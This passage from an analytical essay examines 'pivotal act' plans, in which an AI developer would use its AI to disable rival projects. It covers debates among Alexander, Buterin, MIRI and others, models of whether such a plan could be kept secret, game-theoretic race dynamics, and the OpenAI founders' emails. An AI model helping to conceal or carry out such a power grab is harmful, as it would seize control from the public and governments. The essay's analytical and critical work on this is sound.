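Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in AI safety, took a milder position in the same 2022 discussion. He agreed that founding a company in order to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he argued that a developer who becomes able to destroy all competing AI projects has learned that AI has advanced quickly, that others are probably close behind, and that regulation has proved inadequate, since it didn't stop this developer. Alexander proposed spreading a norm that a good person who happens to end up in this position should take the opportunity.

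He did not think the norm would necessarily speed up a race. He argued that bad people who want power can carry out pivotal acts with or without the norm, and that good people should be just as happy for another good person to get there first. He acknowledged that "good" and "bad" were simplistic, but didn't think adding moral complexity would change the argument much.

The norm avoids some of the harm Critch described, because a company with no plan doesn't need to recruit people hostile to the rest of the world and has no secret for a new employee to betray. But if careful developers publicly adopt the norm, every rival knows what a leader who considers itself good will do once it can. One commenter pointed out that a sensible developer would have drawn Alexander's conclusions long before it had the AI. It would then know both that it might gain this power and what it should do under the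 norm, which is close to having a plan.

Alexander was more worried that a team would act before it was sure its AI was aligned. He thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could handle this, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. One reason is that if several teams make the calculation separately, the team that most overestimates the safety of its AI is likely to act first. That team also stands to gain enormous power, which makes it a poor judge of whether to act and gives outsiders a reason to distrust even an honest assessment.

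Another commenter proposed a contract to deal with part of this problem. Developers would agree in advance that when one of them built the first AGI, the others would stop on request, and the winner would treat them well in return. The winner would then need force only against the few who had refused to sign. The losers would still have to trust the winner's promise when they had the least power to enforce it.

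### A fallback if no global pause comes

In October 2026, Alexander defended a different fallback in *Against SURA*. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop building advanced AI even if their competitors carry on, that their employees should quit, and that a country that takes alignment seriously should restrict AI even if other countries race ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's objection in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause, which he calls Plan A, is the best option and worth trying for, but probably won't happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance lies in Plan C, his name for everything else, and that careful companies would throw that chance away by stopping alone.

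In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the fallback, Plan C, in more detail. In his account, the careful companies race to widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. None of these steps uses AI to shut down a rival by force, so Plan C as described is not a plan for a pivotal act.

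Outsiders may still suspect a pivotal act, because they will want to know what the released AI is supposed to do about the careless companies. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) already interprets Anthropic's behaviour as heading for "a gamble on a pivotal act".

Buterin objects that Plan C fails a moral test that Alexander used to promote. In the 2010s, Alexander argued for methods such as honest debate, which favour people who are right, over methods such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. He also urged people to behave in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Anyone who believes they are the good side can race for a lead, and Buterin thinks Plan C is much the same as the openly domineering version he quotes from an American technology entrepreneur. He writes that, beyond a certain point, imposing one's own idea of justice on others starts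 to look indistinguishable from selfishness. This is a serious difficulty for any company that relies on its good intentions to reassure people, because rivals and foreign governments can see that the company is accelerating but not why.

In a reply quoted at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause by everyone, including governments. His second is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that they may fail to arrange one. He opposes pressing the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. For example, he would like every country to give up nuclear weapons under a treaty, but he doesn't think any country should disarm alone while its enemies keep theirs.

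Ben Pace answers with a story about Mexico. Drug cartels are building up forces to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens builds up its own forces to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. The story fits a pivotal act better than Plan C, since Alexander's careful companies would prefer a pause to taking power. Still, it shows why a government might not tolerate a company that seeks overwhelming power as a precaution, even if the company has good intentions.

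Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander ignored a better way to stop alone. A leading company could halt its work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others did not follow. The company would not have to trust its rivals first, and its pause would give them evidence that it was willing to hold back. Irving also disputes that a company will more readily promise to pause if others do. To keep that promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how competitors would respond, which companies tend not to do. His own proposal partly shares this problem, because the company must eventually judge whether others have followed, but by then it has already paused.

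Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that more than Plan A is needed. He also agrees that many actions meant to bring about a pause harm the fallback, but thinks this is often false of the specific actions in dispute. He thinks those help both plans, though by different amounts, and he expects, without being certain, that reasonable forms of SURA would help even Plan C on balance. A pivotal act is harder to combine with cooperation than most of what they discuss, because a company can do alignment research without threatening anyone, but a plan to disable its rivals threatens all of them.

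The order in which people try things matters too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His fallback includes efforts to slow China down, which would also do some damage to trust. But he has published the plan, and China could avoid the fallback by reaching a deal, whereas other countries have no such choice when a pivotal act is planned in secret.

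### How MIRI came to argue for a treaty

MIRI's 2017 strategy relied on somebody building an aligned AGI, but by 2024 it had largely given up on that happening in time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were its new top priority. It had grown increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Gretta Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) stated that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down such development worldwide, and that MIRI believed nothing less would prevent a misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

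MIRI has since taken this case to the general public. In November 2026, it launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction, with plans for cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but doubted that the advertisement would persuade newcomers, because it contains no explanation of its claim that superintelligence threatens everything people love.

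Yudkowsky's move is less of a reversal than it may seem. His 2022 argument against relying on restraint made an exception for a complete worldwide stop, and the treaty he now supports is an attempt at something close to that. He is now willing to put effort into an option he had treated as practically impossible. In 2026 he was surprised to find politicians more sensible than he had believed, which suggests that his m has risen somewhat.

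MIRI's change of strategy doesn't show that it thinks m is high. Under the formula, if exposure would end all hope of cooperation, working for a treaty is better whenever m is greater than (1−q)u. MIRI's growing pessimism about alignment lowers u, because a pivotal act needs an AI that does what its makers intend. If the direct chance of success fell from 4% to 0.1% while a treaty's chance stayed at 1%, the treaty would go from being the worse option to being ten times as likely to succeed. MIRI reports that both estimates changed, but gives no figures.

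MIRI had no AGI and was not trying to build one, so it was not choosing between carrying out a pivotal act and campaigning for a treaty either. A company with the most advanced AI in the world might put u much higher and trust its own alignment work more than MIRI does. It could accept everything MIRI says about the danger and still reach Wentworth's conclusion.

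## Whether a plan could be kept secret, and whether it should be

A company that decided to risk the loss of trust would have to hide its plan until it could act. Rivals who knew of it could move their data and hardware out of reach, and a government could seize the company's computers. In the earlier example, where exposure cut the chance of cooperation from 20% to 5%, perfect secrecy would raise the plan's total chance of success only from 8.8% to 14.5%. That is still below the original 20% chance of cooperation, because nine attempts in ten would fail.

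### How a plan could come out

Former employees are the most obvious source of a leak. Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic, describes events there between October 2022 and May 2023 in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), published more than three years later. He chose stories that respected the spirit of his confidentiality agreements and hoped that former colleagues and people at other labs would fill in the rest. He also wrote that Anthropic now has many silos and secrets, and that he has very little idea what happens there overall. Somebody in his position could describe the mood among staff but would probably never hear of a plan that only the executives knew.

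Other confidential matters at Anthropic have stayed secret for very different lengths of time. 雷峰网's *5 年前的机密文档被泄露*, an article on a Chinese technology site, covers a confidential research roadmap from 2021 that leaked in October 2026. The roadmap stayed secret for longer than many pivotal act plans would need to. Also in October 2026, the press obtained a draft AI safety bill after Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, suggests that the company was still offering the draft in September, so it may have stayed private for only a few weeks.

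Secretive habits can themselves attract attention. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, draws on accounts from investors and current and former employees. While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly wrote memos on an offline computer and handed out printed copies. He also made many of his team's code repositories and chat channels private. This may have protected the memos' contents, but colleagues remembered the precautions and eventually described them to a reporter.

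Current employees have more reason to be careful. Carlsmith (2025) showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, his post on why he was joining the company, to its communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. People who have left can respond quickly. According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei said in a September interview that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

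Some kinds of act would be easier to detect from purchases and construction than others. Drones, pulse devices or nanotechnology would need suppliers, factories and test sites. A commenter under Critch's first post argued that even a superhuman AI would need supporters to build new supply chains and machinery before it could have much influence on the world. A cyberattack or propaganda campaign could run on computers the company already uses for its products. Outsiders may also see a building without learning what it is for. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) links to a Reuters report about a biology lab that Anthropic had quietly set up for its drug programme, and a lab with a hidden second purpose might look the same.

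Courts can order a company to hand over internal messages, and litigation has already made some of OpenAI's 2017 emails public. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose more. By late October 2026, Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document in which a US company describes its business and risks before listing its shares (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A plan to attack competitors would matter a great deal to investors, so executives who left it out would risk charges of securities fraud. Shareholders who sued could demand more documents.

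California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if those employees report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not to newspapers, so the government might well learn of a plan before the public did. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and an attack that executives ordered and supervised might fall outside it. California's general whistleblower law would help in that case, because it protects employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities, and breaking into competitors' computers is a crime.

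The AI might refuse to take part. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes how the company wants them to think and behave. The January 2026 version prohibits Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power in the past needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that using AIs instead would remove this check unless the AIs could refuse too. Anthropic also treats concealment as a sign that someone is seeking power illegitimately.

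A refusal by Claude would obstruct the plan without necessarily exposing it, because Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, for now, to practically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. The constitution covers only the general-purpose models, so the company could train a special model without these rules. The staff who trained it would have a good reason to ask what it was for.

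Foreign intelligence services might also discover a plan. Vendrov recalls an FBI agent telling Anthropic's staff that several such services were probably already targeting the company. A foreign government that stole evidence of a plan could keep quiet and prepare its own response, so the company might still believe the plan was secret.

### Estimating the chance of a leak

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a model of how long groups can keep secrets, mainly to show that claims such as a faked moon landing are implausible. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that the members want to keep the secret, that each has the same small chance of leaking it, and that a single leak exposes everything. He leaves out discovery by outsiders. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, the chance that nobody leaks it that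 year is (1−p)^N. The chance that somebody does is therefore 1−(1−p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate, so the chance L of a leak within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t[1−(1−p)^N])

To estimate p, he took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The secrets were PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. The last column of the table applies his rates to a plan that 200 people know about for three years.

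| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year | Chance of a leak among 200 people in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 | 0.25% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 | 0.25% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 13% |

If these rates apply to an AI company, the plan would probably stay secret. Grimes's pessimistic conclusions were about conspiracies of at least 1,000 people, and a pivotal act might need far fewer.

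The published formula wrongly implied that, for groups that shrink as members die, the chance that a secret has come out rises to a peak and then falls. It cannot fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. Within days, readers criticised both the equations and Grimes's input values in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). Five weeks after publication, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected version. The two formulas give the same answer when the size of the group is constant, so the correction does not change the figures in the table.

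The correction does matter for a company with staff turnover, because people who leave still know the secret. Suppose 50 of the 200 leave each year and the company replaces them. After three years, 350 people would have known of the plan. At the FBI rate, the corrected formula gives an 18% chance of a leak instead of 13%.

The headcounts are a larger problem. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff to get the lowest plausible leak rate, although far fewer people probably knew about the program. For the FBI case, he counted 500 forensic staff, but only 28 of them did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. He used the larger number because the whistleblower exposed problems across the whole department. Counting only those 28 makes the estimated leak rate about 18 times higher, and raises the chance of a leak among 200 people in three years from 13% to about 83%. Because the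 result depends so heavily on the choice of headcount, the model cannot settle whether a plan would come out.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points to other errors, some of which work in the opposite direction. Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many never did, so his sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. A leak may also fail to convince anyone. Before Edward Snowden revealed PRISM with proof in 2013, an AT&T technician and two NSA employees had disclosed related surveillance, to little effect. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a health service employee sent an editorial to two major newspapers, and nothing happened.

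Hagen also cites the objection that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. They worked at or for the institution and learned of it. At an AI company, the people who might talk therefore include engineers who notice unexplained computer use or a strange request to a model. An executive who counts only the people briefed on the plan will underestimate the risk of exposure.

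How likely any of them is to talk depends on what they would lose and gain. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes what the philosopher Charles Pigden calls "defectibility", which is high when defectors risk little and stand to gain a lot. Snowden faced prosecution by the US government. An AI researcher who reported a planned crime to the authorities would probably face much less, perhaps a lawsuit and the loss of a well-paid job, and could find work elsewhere. Someone who joined the company to prevent a catastrophe might also feel obliged to speak if they thought the plan could cause one. But the executives could choose people who believe in the plan, and who may think that revealing it would doom everyone.

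A secret shared by 200 employees of an AI company is probably much less safe than the lowest figures in the table suggest. A group of five would be far more likely to keep it, with only about a 6% chance of a leak in three years even at the high rate from the 28 analysts. As AI systems become able to do more of the work, a company could come closer to needing only five people, provided those systems don't refuse.

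### Suspicion without a leak

Others can also come to believe in a plan that nobody has leaked, or that does not exist. In a November 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, CA23 concluded from Anthropic's conduct that the company is heading for a gamble on a pivotal act. The post calls this the company's "revealed strategy", after the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. CA23 believes that Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It would then complete an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and attempt the pivotal act.

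CA23 thinks this strategy is deeply flawed but grants six points in its favour:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full.
- The strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.
- People today are not especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
- Anthropic's models are less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's.
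- Commercial success is very useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The point about gathering power would reassure few people outside Anthropic. Anyone who already suspected the company of wanting to overrule everyone else could read it as a motive.

This is an outsider's reading of the strategy, and the evidence is better for its early stages, racing and then pausing, than for the last, disabling rivals. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, openly defends racing and then pausing as a fallback, so that part is hardly secret. He thinks the main advantage is that researchers could then work with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He imagines leads of two or six months, while CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than one month. But a company can race for profit or influence and pause because it is worried, so neither step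 shows that it means to disable its rivals afterwards.

Anthropic's public position is different. In a September 2026 essay, which rahulxyz quotes, Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wrote it two months before CA23's post, so it was not a reply to that post. Mowshowitz (2026) lists Amodei in *Being Against Handoverism* among the opponents of "handoverism", the idea of planning to let AIs take charge of the world. Someone who opposes handoverism could still support a pivotal act, since people would still direct the AI. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know a handover is a bad solution but have nothing better, so they talk vaguely about doing something democratic.

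If he is right, the company may have no final stage in mind at all. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* thought that Anthropic did not seem to make planning or thinking about the future an institutional priority, and that opinionated members of its alignment science team often disagreed with its leaders. MIRI's president Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, argues that the company does not behave sensibly even by its leaders' own beliefs. An observer who assumes a single strategy behind everything a company does could easily mistake improvisation and internal compromise for a plan.

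Denials will not necessarily help. A company with a secret plan would deny it too, and some readers have stopped giving weight to what AI companies say. rahulxyz points out that after executives had agreed on the need to slow down, their companies released several more models that seemed to beat their previous best results, and recommends ignoring everything the labs say about risk. Other observers see Anthropic's belief in its own safety as a source of danger. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that this belief gives the company licence to favour its own business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. His conclusion does not depend on a secret plan, but someone who accepts it will find CA23's conclusion easier to believe.

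Jokes about pivotal acts make this worse. Critch wanted to discourage them because people might take them literally. An employee's joke may also seem like inside information, unlike an outsider's blog post.

### Whether openness is better

Since secrecy may fail and suspicion can grow without a leak, it might be better to discuss pivotal acts openly. Bensinger argued for this in his reply to Critch. He thought many people believed a pivotal act might be necessary but kept quiet because they feared others would abandon the norms of scholarly discussion. If so, nobody checks their reasoning. He wanted people to spend years comparing scenarios, assigning probabilities and looking for less destructive options. Otherwise, he worried, an AI project might adopt a poorly considered plan at the last minute.

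He also argued that stigma is a bad bet even for people who think a pivotal act is probably unnecessary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will need one. Making the subject unmentionable slightly improves the prospects in the other 90% of cases and gives up on the 10%. Critch would presumably reply that the effect on the 90% isn't slight, because fear of such acts damages the cooperation those cases depend on.

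Bensinger complained more broadly that people worried about AI soften what they say to seem normal. Because they all soften it in the same direction, listeners notice that they are not being candid and find it harder to learn what anyone really thinks. If a researcher avoids the subject in public but discusses it in private, and the private conversation comes out, people will trust that researcher less than one who wrote about it openly.

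Another commenter objected to how Critch had publicised the subject. Critch had warned that such intentions would alienate other institutions, and the commenter replied that a post drawing attention to them in a very negative light would do the same. The commenter also thought that the word "intentions", in scare quotes, suggested evil intentions, when these people wanted to prevent extinction, and would have preferred to speak of misguided plans. The commenter argued that a community needs neutral terms so that it can have difficult discussions without a backlash from outsiders.

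The commenter was probably right that wording matters, and Amodei has described a similar backlash. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that at the height of public worry in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and helped turn AI risk into a polarised issue. Amodei is not a neutral witness, because he runs a company that those critics wanted to restrain. He also does not single out pivotal acts. Still, his account suggests that alarming proposals can damage the reputation of people who never made them.

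Neutral vocabulary does little to solve this problem. An outsider who learns that a "pivotal act" can mean destroying other companies' hardware will be alarmed whatever it is called, and may be more alarmed that a community needed a bland name for it. Critch, who works in the field, also publicly criticized such plans in his post. If outsiders later discovered the idea, it would help that researchers had already argued against it.

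Jan Kulveit disagreed with Bensinger about where pivotal acts are stigmatized. He agreed that the wider world would be suspicious of many of these proposals if it paid attention, but he thought many people on LessWrong took pivotal acts for granted and dismissed gentler proposals as too optimistic. He wanted more discussion there of "boring" solutions that most of the world could accept. If he was right, more open discussion on the forum would do little good unless it included people who did not share those assumptions.

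Bensinger's argument is strongest for researchers who are asking whether a pivotal act could ever be justified. They can publish their reasoning without threatening anyone in particular. A company that means to attack its rivals cannot be as open, because the attack depends on surprise. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the actor would have to hide the principle behind it to succeed. Police raids also depend on surprise, but they pass this test because the police can announce in advance that they raid criminals, and under what rules, without making raids impossible. If a company announced that it would disable its competitors once it could, they would have time to prepare and governments would have a reason to stop it.

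Companies without such a plan could say publicly what they would do with a large lead, who would have to approve it and what they rule out. They could also let outside inspectors check their computer use and internal records. Inspectors might still miss an agreement among five executives, but they would make it harder for those executives to carry out an attack unnoticed.

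## Whether a known plan makes rivals race

Critch expected that competitors would race out of fear if they learned of a plan to disable them. But a company already building AI as fast as it can cannot speed up in response. The effect of exposure therefore depends on how many developers would otherwise hold back, and how far their restraint relies on trusting each other.

### Restraint that depends on trust

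In game theory, each side in a trust dilemma prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Suppose two companies can each race towards AGI or hold back. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the first company on an arbitrary scale. The second company's values mirror these.

| | Second company holds back | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company holds back | 4 | 0 |
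| First company races | 3 | 2 |

A company that races alone gains a lead but risks building an AI that nobody knows how to align, so it would do better if both companies held back. Its worst outcome is to hold back while the other company races.

Let p be the probability the first company assigns to the second holding back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1−p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. Although both companies would prefer that neither raced, each needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

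Now suppose that the first company starts with 80% confidence that the second is trustworthy. A trustworthy company in this example always holds back, and an untrustworthy one always races. Holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the first company holds back. Then somebody leaks a memo from the second company about disabling its competitors. An untrustworthy company would produce such a memo with probability 0.5. A trustworthy one would do so with probability 0.1, perhaps because an employee was speculating. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new level of trust:

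(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

For the first company, holding back is now worth about 1.8 and racing about 2.4, so it races. The second company expects this and has to race too, even if it never doubted the first company's intentions. A memo from one company has left both with 2 instead of 4.

Weaker evidence might not be enough to start a race. If the first company begins with 80% trust in its rival, it races only if the evidence is more than twice as likely to come from an untrustworthy company as from a trustworthy one. If an employee's joke about melting chip factories is only 1.5 times as likely, it lowers trust to 73%, and the first company still holds back. A second, unrelated joke of the same kind lowers trust to 64%, and the company races. A company that began with 95% trust would still have 79% after reading the memo, so it would hold back. Exposure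 therefore does the most harm between rivals who trusted each other only just enough to hold back.

Verification means technical or legal checks that a party is keeping an agreement. Suppose the companies have checks that reveal a race early enough for the one holding back to restart before it falls far behind. Holding back alone is then less disastrous, so its value might rise from 0 to 1.5. Holding back becomes the better choice when 4p + 1.5(1−p) is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above 1/3. The 44% trust that remains after the leak is enough for both companies to hold back, even though neither trusts the other more than before. This assumes that they had the checks in place before the memo leaked or can still agree on them afterward.

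### States that fear losing to each other

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same kind of game to study a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. They grant the claim, made by advocates of such a race, that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are well informed and rational, and put their own survival first. They conclude that on these assumptions racing is self-defeating, because it could provoke a nuclear-armed rival to attack and could let whoever controlled the AI end democracy at home. A decisive advantage would also require a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

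A state that understood all this would prefer mutual restraint, but it might still race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead. It considers that result just as bad, because either China loses control of the AI or the United States is at China's mercy. A state that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10% risk over the 20% risk, even though it is also risking everyone else's lives.

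In this example, the United States would refrain from building the AI if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Exposure could raise its estimate above that threshold. Suppose the estimate started at 5%, and the United States then found evidence that was five times as likely if China meant to go ahead as if it did not. The estimate would rise to about 21%, and the United States would build the AI itself. The example leaves out the risks of war and of a domestic seizure of power, both reasons to refrain.

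Under Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs, restraint survives a much larger loss of trust than under the two companies' payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Their text requires racing alone to be worth 2 and restraint alone 0, though their printed table swaps these two values. With the values from the text, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above 1/9. The leaked memo, which cut trust from 80% to 44%, would therefore not start a race. Starting from 80% trust, a state would race only if the evidence were more than 32 times as likely to come from an untrustworthy state as from a trustworthy one.

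The difference between 2/3 and 1/9 comes mainly from how much each side would lose if both raced. People who persuade governments that a race would be catastrophic therefore also make restraint less vulnerable to a leak. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about verification, which they think could work even if it were far from perfect. They say it makes cheating visible without changing the payoffs. If a race takes years, a state that detects cheating early also has time to respond. Raising the value of restraining alone to 1.5 adds this to their account.

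A known plan for a pivotal act would make an attack by a rival more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, do not know how close the project is, or believe they can win. Rivals who learned of a plan to disable everyone else's AI would understand what superintelligence would mean, and would probably monitor the project well enough to know how close it was. If they still thought they could win, the race would be very close, and nobody would have the lead that MIRI wanted for work on safety.

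This reasoning applies less well to companies. A company's owners may accept a risk that a state focused on survival would not, or may not believe in the danger at all. If they prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, they are not in a trust dilemma and will race even if they trust their rivals completely.

### When one winner can stop everyone

A short forum post, *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, models the plan itself using two equally capable developers who each decide once whether to accelerate. Accelerating risks a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both, and the status quo is worth 0. Each developer would rather build the first friendly AI than have the other build it, but prefers the other's friendly AI to catastrophe.

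The post compares two cases. In the first, the first developer to build a friendly AI immediately controls all other AI development, so the world runs the risk of an unsafe AI only once, even if both developers race. In the second, neither developer can stop the other, so if both race, both AIs get built, and the world survives only if both are safe.

Suppose each AI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1. Building the first friendly AI is worth 1, and seeing the rival build it is worth 0.5. Racing alone is then worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6, or −0.2, and holding back while the rival races is worth −0.4. If both race and neither can stop the other, both AIs are safe only 16% of the time, and the race is worth −0.72 to each developer. A developer should then hold back whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to trust its rival.

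If the winner can stop everyone else, a race between the two is worth −0.3 to each. That is better than the −0.4 for holding back while the rival races, so a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. Mutual restraint is still possible, but now each developer must believe the chance that the other will hold back is above 1/3. The power to carry out a pivotal act turns a game in which restraint is always best into a trust dilemma.

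On these numbers, a pivotal act would save lives in a world that was going to race anyway, because the same power makes a race less deadly (−0.3 rather than −0.72). But the prospect of the act also gives developers a reason to race that they would not otherwise have had.

The result depends on the assumption that a second developer adds no danger by joining a race that one winner will end. Critch would reject that assumption. If competition makes both developers careless, joining makes the race more dangerous. Racing also requires expensive computing power, so a developer with little chance of winning might prefer to save its money. The model also leaves out any third developer who could race while the other two held back, and it assumes that the act works immediately.

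*Claim* warns that a computer algebra program did the calculations and that nobody checked the results carefully. The conditions for the two cases are simple enough to work out by hand, and they are correct. However, the post is wrong that mutual restraint never survives if players occasionally make mistakes. If each developer strictly prefers to hold back as long as the other does, a small enough chance of a mistake will not change its choice.

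### What OpenAI's founders feared

Nobody has documented a company speeding up because it discovered a rival's plan for a pivotal act. The nearest evidence comes from emails that became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against the company and Sam Altman in 2024. The emails show that the founders started OpenAI as a competitor partly because they worried that one person would end up controlling AGI.

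They had in mind Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) recounts that Musk tried and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind. It also quotes an email that Altman sent him on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats as undisputed that the founders had reached this conclusion about Google before they set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015.

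On 22 February 2016, Musk told Brockman that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He was replying to a question about salaries, and his answer was to offer more. Fear of DeepMind's intentions led OpenAI to compete harder.

By September 2017, some of the founders had the same fear about Musk. They were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI, and on 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed him and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts" (published in full by OpenAI, 2024). They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and added, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So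 do we." They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. The court's order quotes his reply and gives the same date, and Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the case documents.

The founders feared Hassabis but had not uncovered a plan of his. In these emails, they attribute a philosophy to him but cite no document or statement in which he proposed to rule anything or to disable other companies' AI. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes him as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. The founders may still have been right to worry about what Google would do with AGI.

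With Musk, there was at least a written proposal, though it was for control of a company. He expected his initial control to "change quickly" and had in mind a board of about 16 people, with a quarter of the influence for himself. He had also said he did not want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure would let him keep control if he changed his mind. They were reacting more to the power he would have than to his stated plans. Rivals could have the same worry about any company with a commanding lead in AI, whether or not it planned a pivotal act.

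The closest thing in the released messages to a proposal for action against a rival is from 16 February 2018, when Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, urged Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do so "in a meaningful way" and suggested a phone call. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes the exchange, in which neither of them specifies a method.

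Both sides chose what to publicise while fighting a lawsuit, so these emails are not a complete or neutral record. The trial did not settle whose account was right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The founders also had other motives. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes private notes from September 2017 in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also worried that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics".

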